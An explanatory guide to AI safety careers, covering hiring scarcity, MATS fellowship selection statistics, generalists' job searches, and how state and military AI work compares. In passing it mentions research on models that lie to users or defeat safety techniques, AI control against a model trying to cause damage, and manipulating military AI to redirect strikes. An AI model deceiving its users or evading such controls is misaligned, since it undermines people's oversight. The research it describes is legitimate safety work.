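# Careers in beneficial AI, and whether state or military AI work is a realistic alternative

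## What beneficial AI work is, and what would make an alternative realistic

Beneficial AI work is any job whose main purpose is to make artificial intelligence turn out well for people. Its core is AI safety, which is research and engineering to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, by accident or by misuse. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Beneficial AI work also includes policy, security, management and training newcomers. Its employers are AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments.

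Far more people want these jobs than can get them. Some of those who miss out, or expect to, consider state AI work instead. This is work done by government employees or funded by a government, and some of it is military. Whether it is a realistic alternative depends a good deal on which safety job and which state job someone is comparing.

### The kinds of work

Technical safety research ranges from experiments on today's models to mathematics about future ones. At the experimental end, teams do a lot of programming and work directly with machine-learning models to find risks and ways of reducing them, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A researcher might write a test for whether a model will lie to its user about a mistake, run it a thousand times, and read the failures. A job advertisement from Anthropic, one of the frontier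 AI companies (the firms that train the most capable general models), describes a more elaborate example, in which staff train a model to defeat a safety technique and then measure how well the existing defences hold. The post pays $350,000 to $500,000 a year, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…'AI 안전' 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 report in the South Korean daily 세계일보.

Theoretical researchers prove theorems or build mathematical frameworks for how future systems might behave. They might spend a day defining exactly what it would mean for a system to report truthfully what it knows, then looking for a case where the definition fails. There are fewer of these jobs, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of the junior ones are probably in universities.

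Engineering overlaps with research, since many of the people who run experiments are software engineers. But frontier companies also have a separate engineering job, which is to put safety ideas into the products that customers use. MATS, a program that trains new safety researchers, describes this job based on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. An engineer might finish a change that reduces harmful answers, then spend the rest of the day checking that the model still follows instructions and writes code as well as before. The job requires years of industry experience, and the companies fill it largely from their own engineering staff.

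AI security staff protect models from theft and tampering, and some also build controls against a model that misbehaves on its own. A security engineer might spend a day attacking her employer's network to see whether an outsider could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* lists frontier companies, think tanks and government institutes among the employers, and describes experience in ordinary information security as far more important than knowledge of AI.

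AI governance is work on the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. Much of it is explaining technical matters to non-technical people. On a typical day, someone in the field might write a two-page memo for a legislator's office on what a safety test can detect, then meet with staff who dislike a proposed bill.

Operations staff handle contracts, recruitment, payroll and events. They might spend a day getting an employment contract signed and finding desks for six new arrivals. A related kind of work, called fieldbuilding, is recruiting and training other people for the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists writing a curriculum, matching beginners with mentors and managing researchers as examples. Research managers at MATS guide and coordinate the researchers in its program. A manager might meet four researchers in a day and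 help one of them cut a project down to something she can finish.

### How many people do it

The best recent count is McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (part-time work added up into whole posts). Of these, 604 do technical work and 500 do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese listed the organisations he could find, 67 active technical ones and 49 non-technical ones, and estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and published research. He admits that these estimates are intuitive guesses. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The 80,000 Hours guide still gives a figure of around 300 technical researchers, but that is also from 2022 and is now out of date.

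A reader of the 2025 count noticed that McAleese's figures for past years kept rising with each revision, and inferred that the true current total is probably 50 to 100% higher than the count. McAleese's reply partly weakens that inference. The earlier figures rose partly because he had added organisations, but also because he now counts each organisation's present staff for every year since its founding. He concedes that he may have undercounted Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that he leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time. If the reader's upper figure is right, the field had about 2,200 people in late 2025.

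A second count, which covers only the companies, comes from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint republished as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* After the companies declined to give numbers, Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to investigate. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The firm counted broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the result too low, though none of them offered a better number. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, which is a fair point about any method that depends on job titles.

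Both counts are probably somewhat out of date. According to LinkedIn figures reported by 세계일보, demand for AI safety staff rose 91% in the year to October 2026, although LinkedIn's category also includes people who build safeguards into ordinary products. The field is still small compared with the AI industry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026, though the number of postings is not the number of people employed.

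### Why employers short of talent reject most applicants

In *It's still up to us in 2027*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rodriguez urged listeners to change careers because "we need literally everybody who can help to help." Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, also says that people are the bottleneck. METR can raise the money it wants and offers up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Yet it has only 35 staff and would like to be many times larger, the summary says. Someone who hears these claims and is then rejected a dozen times could reasonably suspect that one of them is false.

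MATS concluded from its interviews that the shortage is mainly of experienced people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse. An organisation with money for ten juniors but nobody to supervise them will hire none, or only the rare applicant who can work alone from the first week. MATS calls this "hyper-selectivity." A bad hire would also use up scarce supervision time, so employers rely most on evidence from having worked with the applicant, or from a respected colleague who has. They find interviews, credentials and even publications less informative. Fellowships, which are paid fixed-term placements with a mentor, are important because they produce that evidence, but they also reject most applicants.

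MATS runs such a fellowship, so it has an interest in this account, and it describes its own study as a synthesis of impressions. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) also attributes the difficulty of getting research jobs to a shortage of managers, but it is not fully independent support because it rests largely on a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. The UK AI Security Institute's *Current openings* provides a little outside evidence. At least four of its eight entries only invite expressions of interest, and the definite vacancies include two lead roles and one for a senior engineer.

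80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. McAleese found that the number of technical posts had been growing by about 21% a year, which would add roughly 130 posts to a base of 604. Even if the increase were three times as large, to allow for undercounting and faster hiring, there would still be about five new fellows for every new post. This ratio isn't a rejection rate, because people also leave existing posts, some fellows return to their degrees, and others start organisations. But either figure would have to be very wrong for there to be enough places for the trained beginners.

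Meanwhile, the jobs that would relieve the pressure go unfilled. Kidd told 80,000 Hours that research managers are hard to find, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Kidd also said that a good manager need not be a great researcher. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it was looking for someone to help run the fellowship at the same time.

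Not every experienced manager can move easily into AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* cites 13 professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made. Supervision is also not the only limit on hiring. Some of the larger organisations that MATS interviewed had room for more people but could not get the headcount approved internally. Juniors may find it harder to get jobs in future. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect to need fewer people for junior technical tasks within two to five years, because AI tools increasingly do those tasks and senior engineers get much more out of the tools than beginners do.

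### Three things that "state AI work" can mean

A person who says "I might work on AI for the government instead" could mean at least three quite different jobs.

Some government staff test AI models for dangerous abilities or write AI policy, including at the AI Security Institute in London and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. This is beneficial AI work under another employer, and McAleese already includes both bodies in his count. Someone who has failed to get a research post at a nonprofit can apply for these jobs and stay in the same field, but will compete with many of the same people.

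Other government AI jobs are in civilian administration, working on software that flags suspicious tax returns, sorts benefit claims or translates forms. Whether such a job counts as beneficial AI work depends on its purpose. An analyst who checks that a welfare agency's model does not wrongly stop people's payments is plainly trying to make AI work well for those people. A developer who installs a chatbot on a licensing website is doing ordinary public service, which may be worthwhile without having much to do with AI safety.

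Military AI work is AI work for armed forces or defence ministries, including work by their contractors. It also covers very different jobs. Back-office staff use AI to order spare parts, schedule maintenance or process personnel records. Testers check whether a system performs reliably before soldiers depend on it. Intelligence staff build tools that search satellite images or intercepted messages. Weapons developers work on systems that select targets, guide munitions or steer armed drones.

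Work can shift between these categories. An image-recognition tool meant to help analysts may end up supplying a list of targets, and the engineer who built it may not learn of the change. Testing is the hardest work to classify. 80,000 Hours points out that militaries already use AI to help plan attacks, and that someone who manipulated such a system could redirect a missile strike. A tester who finds that weakness prevents a terrible accident, but she also makes the weapon more dependable, which may lead a commander to use it sooner. Both effects are real, though supporters of military work tend to stress the first and opponents the second.

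### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow differ in country, employer and pay, so it helps to put the same four questions to each of them.

1. **Can this person get the job?** An opening is no alternative for someone whom the rules exclude. Many state jobs require citizenship, and some require a security clearance, a government's permission to see classified information, which it grants after a background check. Waiting time and pay matter too, because a person with rent due may be unable to wait for an offer.

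2. **What does the work itself do?** The answer has to come from the daily tasks and from the decisions that rest on them. An employer's mission statement is weak evidence. Safety jobs deserve the same scrutiny, since 80,000 Hours itself warns that technical safety research carries some risk of doing harm and that researchers disagree sharply about which approaches help.

3. **Would someone else do it anyway?** This is replaceability, the degree to which the same work would go ahead if a given person declined the job. People usually raise it to excuse a doubtful job, but it also shrinks the credit for a good one that has hundreds of applicants. How far it does so depends on the runner-up. 80,000 Hours argues that in AI safety there is often a significant gap between the best candidate and the second best.

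4. **Can they refuse tasks, leave, and return to safety work later?** A right to refuse is worth little if using it ends a career. Returning depends on career capital, the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that make later jobs easier to get. Government experience can be valuable here, because the employers that MATS interviewed named it as a key gap among governance candidates. Classified technical work may be worth less. If safety employers hire on the word of colleagues they know, an applicant who cannot describe her last three years, and whose referees are strangers to the field, comes back with little that they can use.

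## Entering through a research fellowship: the MATS program

The MATS fellowship, based in Berkeley and London, is one of the best-known ways for a beginner to get a reference that safety employers trust. For summer 2026, it offered 12 weeks of research with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. Each fellow received a $15,000 stipend, a private room, meals and travel, plus $12,000 for computer time for experiments (MATS, 2026).

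Fellows spend the 12 weeks on a research project. They agree on its scope with their mentor, write a plan, and present a poster to people in the field at the end. The mentor meets them for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, and a research manager helps when a project stalls. About three-quarters of fellows then go on to a funded extension of six to twelve months, so an offer often leads to nine months or more of paid research. Pay has risen to $6,400 a month for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

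MATS is open to adults of any nationality, including many who could never get a security clearance, and about half of its fellows are international. Applicants do have to wait several months to start. Applications for summer 2026 closed on 18 January, decisions came between mid-March and early April, and the program began in June.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Detailed figures on the selection come from a set of 31 short analyses, generated on 10 May 2026. They are unsigned and on a general hosting service, not MATS's own website, but someone at MATS, or working for it, almost certainly produced them. The front page, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), uses application records from five cohorts and mentors' ratings of their fellows to make recommendations for the next intake. Another page, MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, cites a memo by Chris Ackerman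 on whether MATS should filter fellows more strictly for their commitment to AI safety. An outsider would be unlikely to have this material. The totals also fit MATS's public announcement of a cohort of 120 fellows, since the analysis counts 126 offers and a few people may have declined.

Calculating from the counts in the tables is safer than relying on the written conclusions. Several conclusions contradict the numbers just above them, and phrases in the technical notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding tool wrote much of the text.

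Applicants began with a form about their background and motivation, which took most people one or two hours, and ticked the research tracks that interested them. A language model then removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models also graded the remaining applications against written rubrics. (MATS forbids applicants to write any part of their answers with a language model unless a task explicitly allows it.) In the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models, the grades went into a formula:

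score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of technical execution, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the research she was applying for. If a physicist and a machine-learning student had identical grades on every part, but the physicist's experience counted as distant and the student's as direct, the physicist's total would be a fifth lower. The multiplier works against some of the people "traditional pipelines may overlook", whom MATS says it welcomes.

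The highest scorers could then apply to streams, each of which is a mentor or group of mentors with a research agenda. Mentors invited some applicants to interviews or short trial tasks called work tests, and the mentors in each stream ranked the applicants they wanted. Those near the top of the lists got offers.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants, of whom the first screen removed only 212. The graded stage removed another 1,187, so nearly two-thirds of applicants never reached a mentor. Mentors ranked 189 of the remaining 804, or 23.5%, though the written summary gives about 30%. Of those 189 people, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

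| Track ticked by the applicant | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

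Applicants could tick several tracks, so the rows overlap, and a theory applicant's offer may have come from an empirical stream. Comparing applicants who ticked the empirical track with those who did not avoids this overlap. The 520 who did not tick it received 19 offers, a rate of 3.7%, against 6.4% for those who did. Applicants who wanted to do only policy research therefore had noticeably worse odds than the headline figure. The summary's claim that compute infrastructure applicants passed most stages more easily is wrong, since that track has the lowest offer rate and the lowest share of applicants reaching mentors.

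Applications have grown, though not steadily. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184, 878, 1,454 and 1,296 completed applications for the four previous cohorts, and 2,210 for summer 2026 (2,203 without duplicates). yeedrag (2025), who applied to the winter 2026 cohort, writes in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* of having heard that MATS accepted 8% that time. This hearsay figure would mean about 104 offers, which is plausible given that MATS called summer 2026 its largest program to date. If the 8% figure is right, offers rose by about a fifth from winter to summer 2026, while applications rose by 70%.

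Some of the new applicants may have been less serious, because MATS shortened the form for summer 2026, and a form that takes an hour attracts people who would not have spent a day on it. If so, 5.7% understates the chances of a well-prepared applicant. However, there is no good evidence that the new applicants were less educated. The table shows the share with doctorates falling from 28% to 8% in a single cohort, but the education levels for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, compared with 98% to 101% in the four earlier cohorts. MATS probably recorded degrees differently that year.

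### How much a rejection reveals

The AI-graded score predicted which applicants mentors would want. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* measures this with AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. Random scores would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.82 among all empirical applicants, but only 0.68 among those who had already reached the mentors. The score was good at spotting applications that mentors would not want, but much worse at ordering the rest.

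It also missed people. MATS let 14 applicants through to the mentors because they had done very well on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, even though their overall scores were too low. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who got through in the regular way. The difference is large, though the groups are tiny.

The applicants mentors want are also not necessarily the ones who do good research. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares application data from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors later gave their fellows. The application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. (The summary gives the figure as less than 25% in every cohort, which is true of only one.) Each sample had between 55 and 67 people. MATS had already selected all of them, and prediction is harder within a group that has passed the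 same filter. The weak result means that someone who narrowly missed out might well have done as good a job as someone who narrowly got in, but not that MATS could select just as well at random.

This affects how much good an accepted fellow should expect to do by taking the place. If she declined, MATS could offer it to one of 63 other people whom mentors had ranked. 80,000 Hours thinks the gap between the best and second-best candidates for a safety job is often significant, and that may be true of a mentor's first choice. But the replacement for a fellow near the bottom of the list of offers would probably be about as good. She might still have strong reasons to accept, but they would mostly concern what she could do afterwards.

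### What repeated applications are worth

With an offer rate of 5.7%, the obvious plan is to apply to many programs. Suppose that they all had MATS's offer rate and that each decision were independent of the others, like separate rolls of a die. The chance of at least one offer from *n* applications would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.057)ⁿ

That comes to about 25% for five applications and 44% for ten.

For most people the true chance is lower, because programs look for many of the same qualities and see the same CV. yeedrag found that most fellowships ask similar questions, and recommends polishing the general application for MATS and pasting the answers into the others. This saves time, but it also repeats whatever put off the first reviewer in the other nine applications.

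To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a fifth of applicants have a 20% chance at every program and the rest have a 2.1% chance, which keeps the average at 5.7%. After ten applications, 89% of the stronger group and 19% of the weaker group would have at least one offer. Overall, 33% of people would have an offer, compared with 44% in the simple calculation, because many offers would go to people who already had one.

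MATS's real applicants differ a lot too. MATS asked them to rank AI risks by importance and scored how closely their order matched its own reference list. Mentors later ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores, but only 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of AI safety experience applicants listed, such as courses and research programs, made almost no difference. This measure of experience is crude, but the result gives little support to the common strategy of taking one more introductory course before applying again.

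Applying also takes time. yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS, 13 of them on applications to particular streams, and reached one work test but got no offer. People rejected at an early stage spend much less time.

Some programs are easier to enter. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* describes what they see as the typical route: an introductory course, a first try at the competitive paid fellowships, an unpaid program such as SPAR or AI Safety Camp, and then another try at the paid ones. An unpaid project can produce a reference from inside the field, and of the types of reference that MATS examined, those from AI safety organisations had the strongest link with selection. The route therefore seems sensible for someone who can go months without a salary, but it is much less realistic for anyone who can't.

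Returning applicants provide a partial test of this advice. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* covers 567 summer 2026 applicants who said they had applied before. Mentors ranked 86 of them (15.2%), compared with 102 of 1,633 first-time applicants (6.2%). The page doesn't give offer numbers for the two groups, but if two-thirds of the ranked applicants in each group received offers, as happened overall, the offer rates would be around 10% and 4%.

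In the page's table, mentors ranked 72 of the 278 returning applicants who reached the mentor stage (26%) and 75 of the 513 first-timers (15%), even though the two groups had nearly the same average score from the AI graders. These figures don't support the claim in the page's summary that most of the gap arose in the early stages and that mentors saw little difference between the groups. The exact percentages are a little uncertain, because the people in this table are labelled "empirical" but outnumber the empirical applicants in the main count. Mentors evidently saw something in returning applicants that the score did not measure. These applicants may have had better references or chosen their streams more carefully, and some mentors may have remembered them.

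None of this shows that reapplying raises a given person's chances. People who came close the first time have more reason to try again than people with nothing new to add. MATS asked only whether someone had applied before, so its data cannot distinguish applicants who improved from those who were always strong. I would conclude only that a first rejection is a poor reason to stop, provided that something in the application has changed.

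### What the 80% figure means

MATS states that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Its autumn 2026 announcement limits the claim to alumni who graduated before 2025. The January post for applicants doesn't explain how MATS calculated the figure, but two surveys allow a rough check.

In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, 46% of the total. Of these, 78% described their work as alignment research or something close to it. That includes 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research, which could mean anything from a well-funded project to unpaid work between jobs. The alumni who didn't reply add even more uncertainty. If none of them were in the field, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%.

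A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, a little over a quarter of the 446 past fellows MATS counted that December. Replying was voluntary, and someone who left AI safety for a job at a bank has less reason to reply. MATS warns that the replies lean towards engaged and successful alumni.

The results are also hard to believe. Across the 106 people in the table, about 95% appear to work for an AI safety organisation and about 81% for a frontier AI company. The categories may overlap, but the table also conflicts with the summary beneath it, which puts safety employment at 50% to 80% or more, while no cohort in the table is below 83%. Someone probably miscoded the answers. The survey therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 80% claim.

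Even if the claim is exactly right, it doesn't measure the fellowship's effect, because MATS picks applicants who already have research skills, motivation and good references. Many of them would have found safety work anyway. If 60% would have done so without it, the program moved 20 people in every hundred into the field. If 75% would have, it moved five.

A fairer test would compare the fellows' careers with those of the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list, excluding any who later got a place. Mentors had ranked both groups, so the groups should be fairly similar. The comparison would still overstate MATS's effect somewhat, since mentors preferred the people who got offers, but it would be far more informative than a survey of fellows alone.

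In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said that better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. They may be wrong, because people are not very good at judging what would have happened to them otherwise. But the answers about references fit what employers told MATS about how they hire, so the fellowship probably helps at least some people get jobs.

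### Which research the fellowships teach

The choice of subject affects both what a fellow's work achieves and which jobs she can get later. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams on the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes to count what was on offer. He had been applying to AI safety positions, mostly without success, and had read many project descriptions. He treats every project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next researchers should learn.

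Garg's findings start with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. The subject has long been prominent at MATS, which planned after its winter 2023–24 program to reduce "such a large interpretability dominance" in its research. Project counts only roughly indicate how many people learn each subject, because one stream may take several fellows and another only one.

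The summer 2026 streams covered a range of research. Neel Nanda's fellows might study how to detect deception in a model, or why a model did something alarming. One stream worked on AI control, keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. The Alignment Research Center wanted people strong in mathematics to work on a theory of how neural networks behave. Another stream built realistic tests of defensive cybersecurity, and its mentors set the direction but let fellows decide how to pursue it.

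Fellows in other streams could propose their own projects. Someone who objects to a kind of research can usually avoid it by choosing her streams carefully, and the commitment ends after 12 weeks unless she applies for the extension. Refusing a task halfway through would be more awkward, because a mentor's reference is a large part of why she joined.

Employers' research priorities can also change while a fellow is training. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and takes the longest extension will finish in about spring 2028, so she would do well to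 learn methods that are useful across research agendas.

For autumn 2026, MATS added a biosecurity track and a track for founders and fieldbuilders. Its policy track encourages applications from people with backgrounds in national security or cybersecurity, so a government job can help someone enter AI safety later, at least on the policy side. In summer 2026, though, only 17 of the 445 applicants who selected policy and strategy got an offer of any kind.

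## Career changers and generalists: the experience of applying in 2026

Many people who want to work on AI safety don't want to do research. The field calls them generalists, though most of them specialize in something else, such as design, accounting or events. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) gives a detailed account of trying to get this kind of work.

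Marais is a freelance web designer and developer who became worried about AI in late 2025. She started by volunteering. She researched user needs and led the redesign of the events page for AISafety.com, a website for newcomers to the field. She also rebuilt the whole IAIGA.org site and set up a database of signatures for the group. She had two calls with career advisers, took a short course from BlueDot (which teaches AI safety online), went to a conference in London and redesigned her portfolio. She spent six months treating her paid work "like a side project." By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no contract.

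Several people who replied to Marais had done no better. One had been out of work for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for operations or similar work. Another had over 20 years' experience in communications and had already worked for AI safety organisations, but saw no sign of the shortage that people kept telling her about. People who found jobs quickly would have had less reason to reply, so the replies can't show how often applicants fail.

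Experienced professionals often get stuck even earlier. A fieldbuilder who met dozens of them at conferences says they commonly take an introductory course, decide to change careers and apply for very competitive jobs. Employers reject them early, sometimes for posts well below their level, and give no feedback. One of them applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and was rejected in the first round without understanding why. After attending a conference on effective altruism, the movement from which much of the AI safety field grew, the applicant said, "Oh, I get it now."

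The fieldbuilder thinks such applicants lack "context," meaning familiarity with the field's organisations, arguments and vocabulary. This is plausible, but the applicant was guessing at the employer's reasons. Commenters on the account offered other explanations, including prejudice against older applicants. One hiring manager said he didn't care about vocabulary but wanted people who had thought seriously about the risks. Without feedback, a rejected applicant can't tell which of these explanations applies, or whether someone else was better.

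Several people told a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in federal, state and local government, that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She replied that public-health staff constantly have to make decisions about new problems with too little information. She heard this criticism in general conversations and about particular projects, but never about a specific job.

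Some employers disagree with what she heard. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), strongly recommends applicants with government backgrounds, and one of the fellows in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) had worked at the Foreign Office. According to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel announcement, the people and operations manager at Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, also came from outside the field and had once worked in Singapore's Public Service Division. These are only a few success stories, but they show that civilian government work doesn't rule someone out.

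### What employers and advisers see

Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied to Marais that he shared her doubts about the usual advice to write publicly. He thought applicants should show that they had succeeded at the kind of work they wanted to do, which usually isn't writing.

West also explained why it's hard to advertise for a highly skilled generalist. If he calls the job "senior," talented young people may not apply. If he asks for anyone who can do a certain task, he mostly selects for confidence. Asking for people who have already done it excludes those who could learn. He can ask colleagues he trusts for names, but then he hires only from his own circle.

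*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, reports anecdotal evidence that generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet employers' expectations. For senior operations jobs, organisations want both experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find people with only one of the two. A commenter on Marais's post sensibly concluded that people should stop saying the field needs generalists and say it needs highly skilled generalists.

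But employers rarely find out what happened to the people they rejected. Another commenter pointed out that everyone an employee knows at work got in, so getting in can look easier than it is. Employers also don't see people who give up before applying. Of 18 experienced professionals interviewed about their attempts to enter the field, seven had come to feel unable to keep investing in the change.

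An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people is much more optimistic. He thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months, and says almost everyone he advised who found work had followed the same basic steps. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how often people who follow those steps find work. If 200 people followed them and 30 found jobs, it would still be true that all the successful people had followed them.

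Many hiring processes also take longer than three months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) notes that most training programs recruit once or twice a year and accept applications for only a short time. A career changer could do everything right and still be waiting for her first decision after three months. The three-month estimate is more realistic for someone who already has in-demand skills and finds an employer that is hiring immediately.

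### What the hiring rounds looked like

Few organisations publish full figures for a hiring round. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (Draganov and Robertson, 2026), one of the more detailed accounts, describes how Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, hired seven researchers at once. Arcadia paid 50 applicants about $200 each for a four-hour work test, in which they had to identify a gap in AI safety research, propose a way to study it and explain how they would spread the results. The team graded the proposals anonymously. Draganov found the test and the references the best indicators of research ability, and used interviews mostly to judge whether people would fit in.

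If all seven hires took the test, about one in seven of those tested got a job. Applicants who had not yet reached the test had worse odds, and hiring seven people at once is unusual for a small organisation. The test cost Arcadia around $10,000, but it let people show what they could do without months of volunteering.

Other rounds were much harder on applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects job. A senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total.

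Beginners also have few advertised jobs to choose from. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covers the public vacancies of eight AI safety organisations and classes only 6% as open to people early in their careers, while 46% have explicitly senior titles. Many of the other advertisements don't specify a level, so the true share open to beginners could be higher. But organisations often fill senior jobs without advertising them, which would make senior jobs an even larger share of the total.

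Policy fellowships are an alternative for people who don't want to do technical research. GovAI, which studies AI governance and trains people to work on it, had a record 74 fellows in its three-month program in 2025 (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* was for people doing projects outside traditional research, and GovAI welcomed applicants with experience in communications, events, operations and fundraising. TechCongress, which places technologists in the US Congress, had only 15 fellows in its 2026 cohort (TechCongress, *Where They're Serving*, 2026).

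*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts roughly 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for, even though most had plenty of applicants. Its author had been in the field for only four months and warns that there is almost no public information on what policy employers need. Still, the unfilled places suggest that some programs reject people for falling below a standard, not only because others were better. An applicant just below that standard has good reason to improve and reapply.

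### Which advice has evidence behind it

The usual advice is to learn the basics, produce a piece of visible work, talk to people in the field and apply widely.

Learning the basics is probably necessary for most jobs, but it doesn't distinguish one applicant from another. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations mentioned BlueDot's courses most often when asked how people should prepare. Yet someone who replied to Marais had taken four of these courses and was still looking for an operations job. MATS's selection data support the same conclusion. Taking one good course and then doing something practical therefore seems better than taking four courses.

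There is more evidence that it helps to produce work an employer can judge. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently, and counted a few impressive projects, as well as years of experience, as evidence of that ability. Arcadia's work test is similar evidence. Neither source tracked whether hires with better projects did better work, but applicants mainly need to know what convinces employers.

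Work that applicants do to show their ability should resemble the job they want. An operations applicant might run a small conference and publish the budget, the schedule and what went wrong. A policy applicant might write a short response to a draft law. Marais's websites were good evidence of her design ability, but they could only get her a contract from an organisation that had money for design. Volunteering for a group that may later hire is therefore more promising than volunteering for one that can't, and it makes sense to agree on an end date.

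A mentored project also gives the applicant a reference. Kairos (2026), which runs the part-time research program SPAR and supports organisers of university groups, identified around 80 people from its programs who had gone on to full-time roles. That is encouraging, but Kairos expects SPAR alone to accept well over 500 people in its current round, and some of the 80 would have found jobs without the programs.

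Contacts clearly matter, though nobody knows how much. The fieldbuilder who met the rejected professionals guesses that organisations fill 30% to 50% of paid jobs without an open hiring round. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), roughly half of those hired in its own searches had never been in its candidate database. This shows that employers find many people elsewhere, but those people weren't necessarily well connected. One man hired by 80,000 Hours was helped by both his work and his contacts. He had built a career platform for AI safety, but 80,000 Hours hired him only after someone in its network had suggested talking to him.

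Asking a stranger a specific question about their work is probably more useful than asking whether they know of any jobs. Marais came back from the London conference with more encouragement, but encouragement is easy to give out of politeness. She would have learned more by asking whether any organisation there had a budget for a designer.

Applying widely has a simple mathematical case. Pivotal runs a research fellowship that accepts about 3% of applicants, and argues in Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* that low odds needn't put people off. An application is worth making if

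chance of an offer × value of the place > hours spent × value of an hour

Pivotal says its main form takes most people under an hour and each mentor's section 15 to 30 minutes. If an applicant spends two hours and values her time at $50 an hour, she uses $100 worth of time. With a 3% chance of getting in, applying is worthwhile if the place is worth more than about $3,300 to her, which a paid fellowship easily could be. Pivotal benefits from having more applicants, but the argument for applying despite low odds is sound for short applications. It's much weaker for a process with eight stages, or for someone whose chance is really 0.3%.

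Acceptance rates also vary by type of program. Larkin cites an estimate that selective full-time programs accept 3% to 10% of applicants, while part-time remote programs accept closer to 20%. The adviser at 80,000 Hours suggests spending about a quarter of applications on dream jobs, half on the main target and the rest on safer jobs that build skills. The exact split is a judgement call, but the safer jobs are important because applicants need an income.

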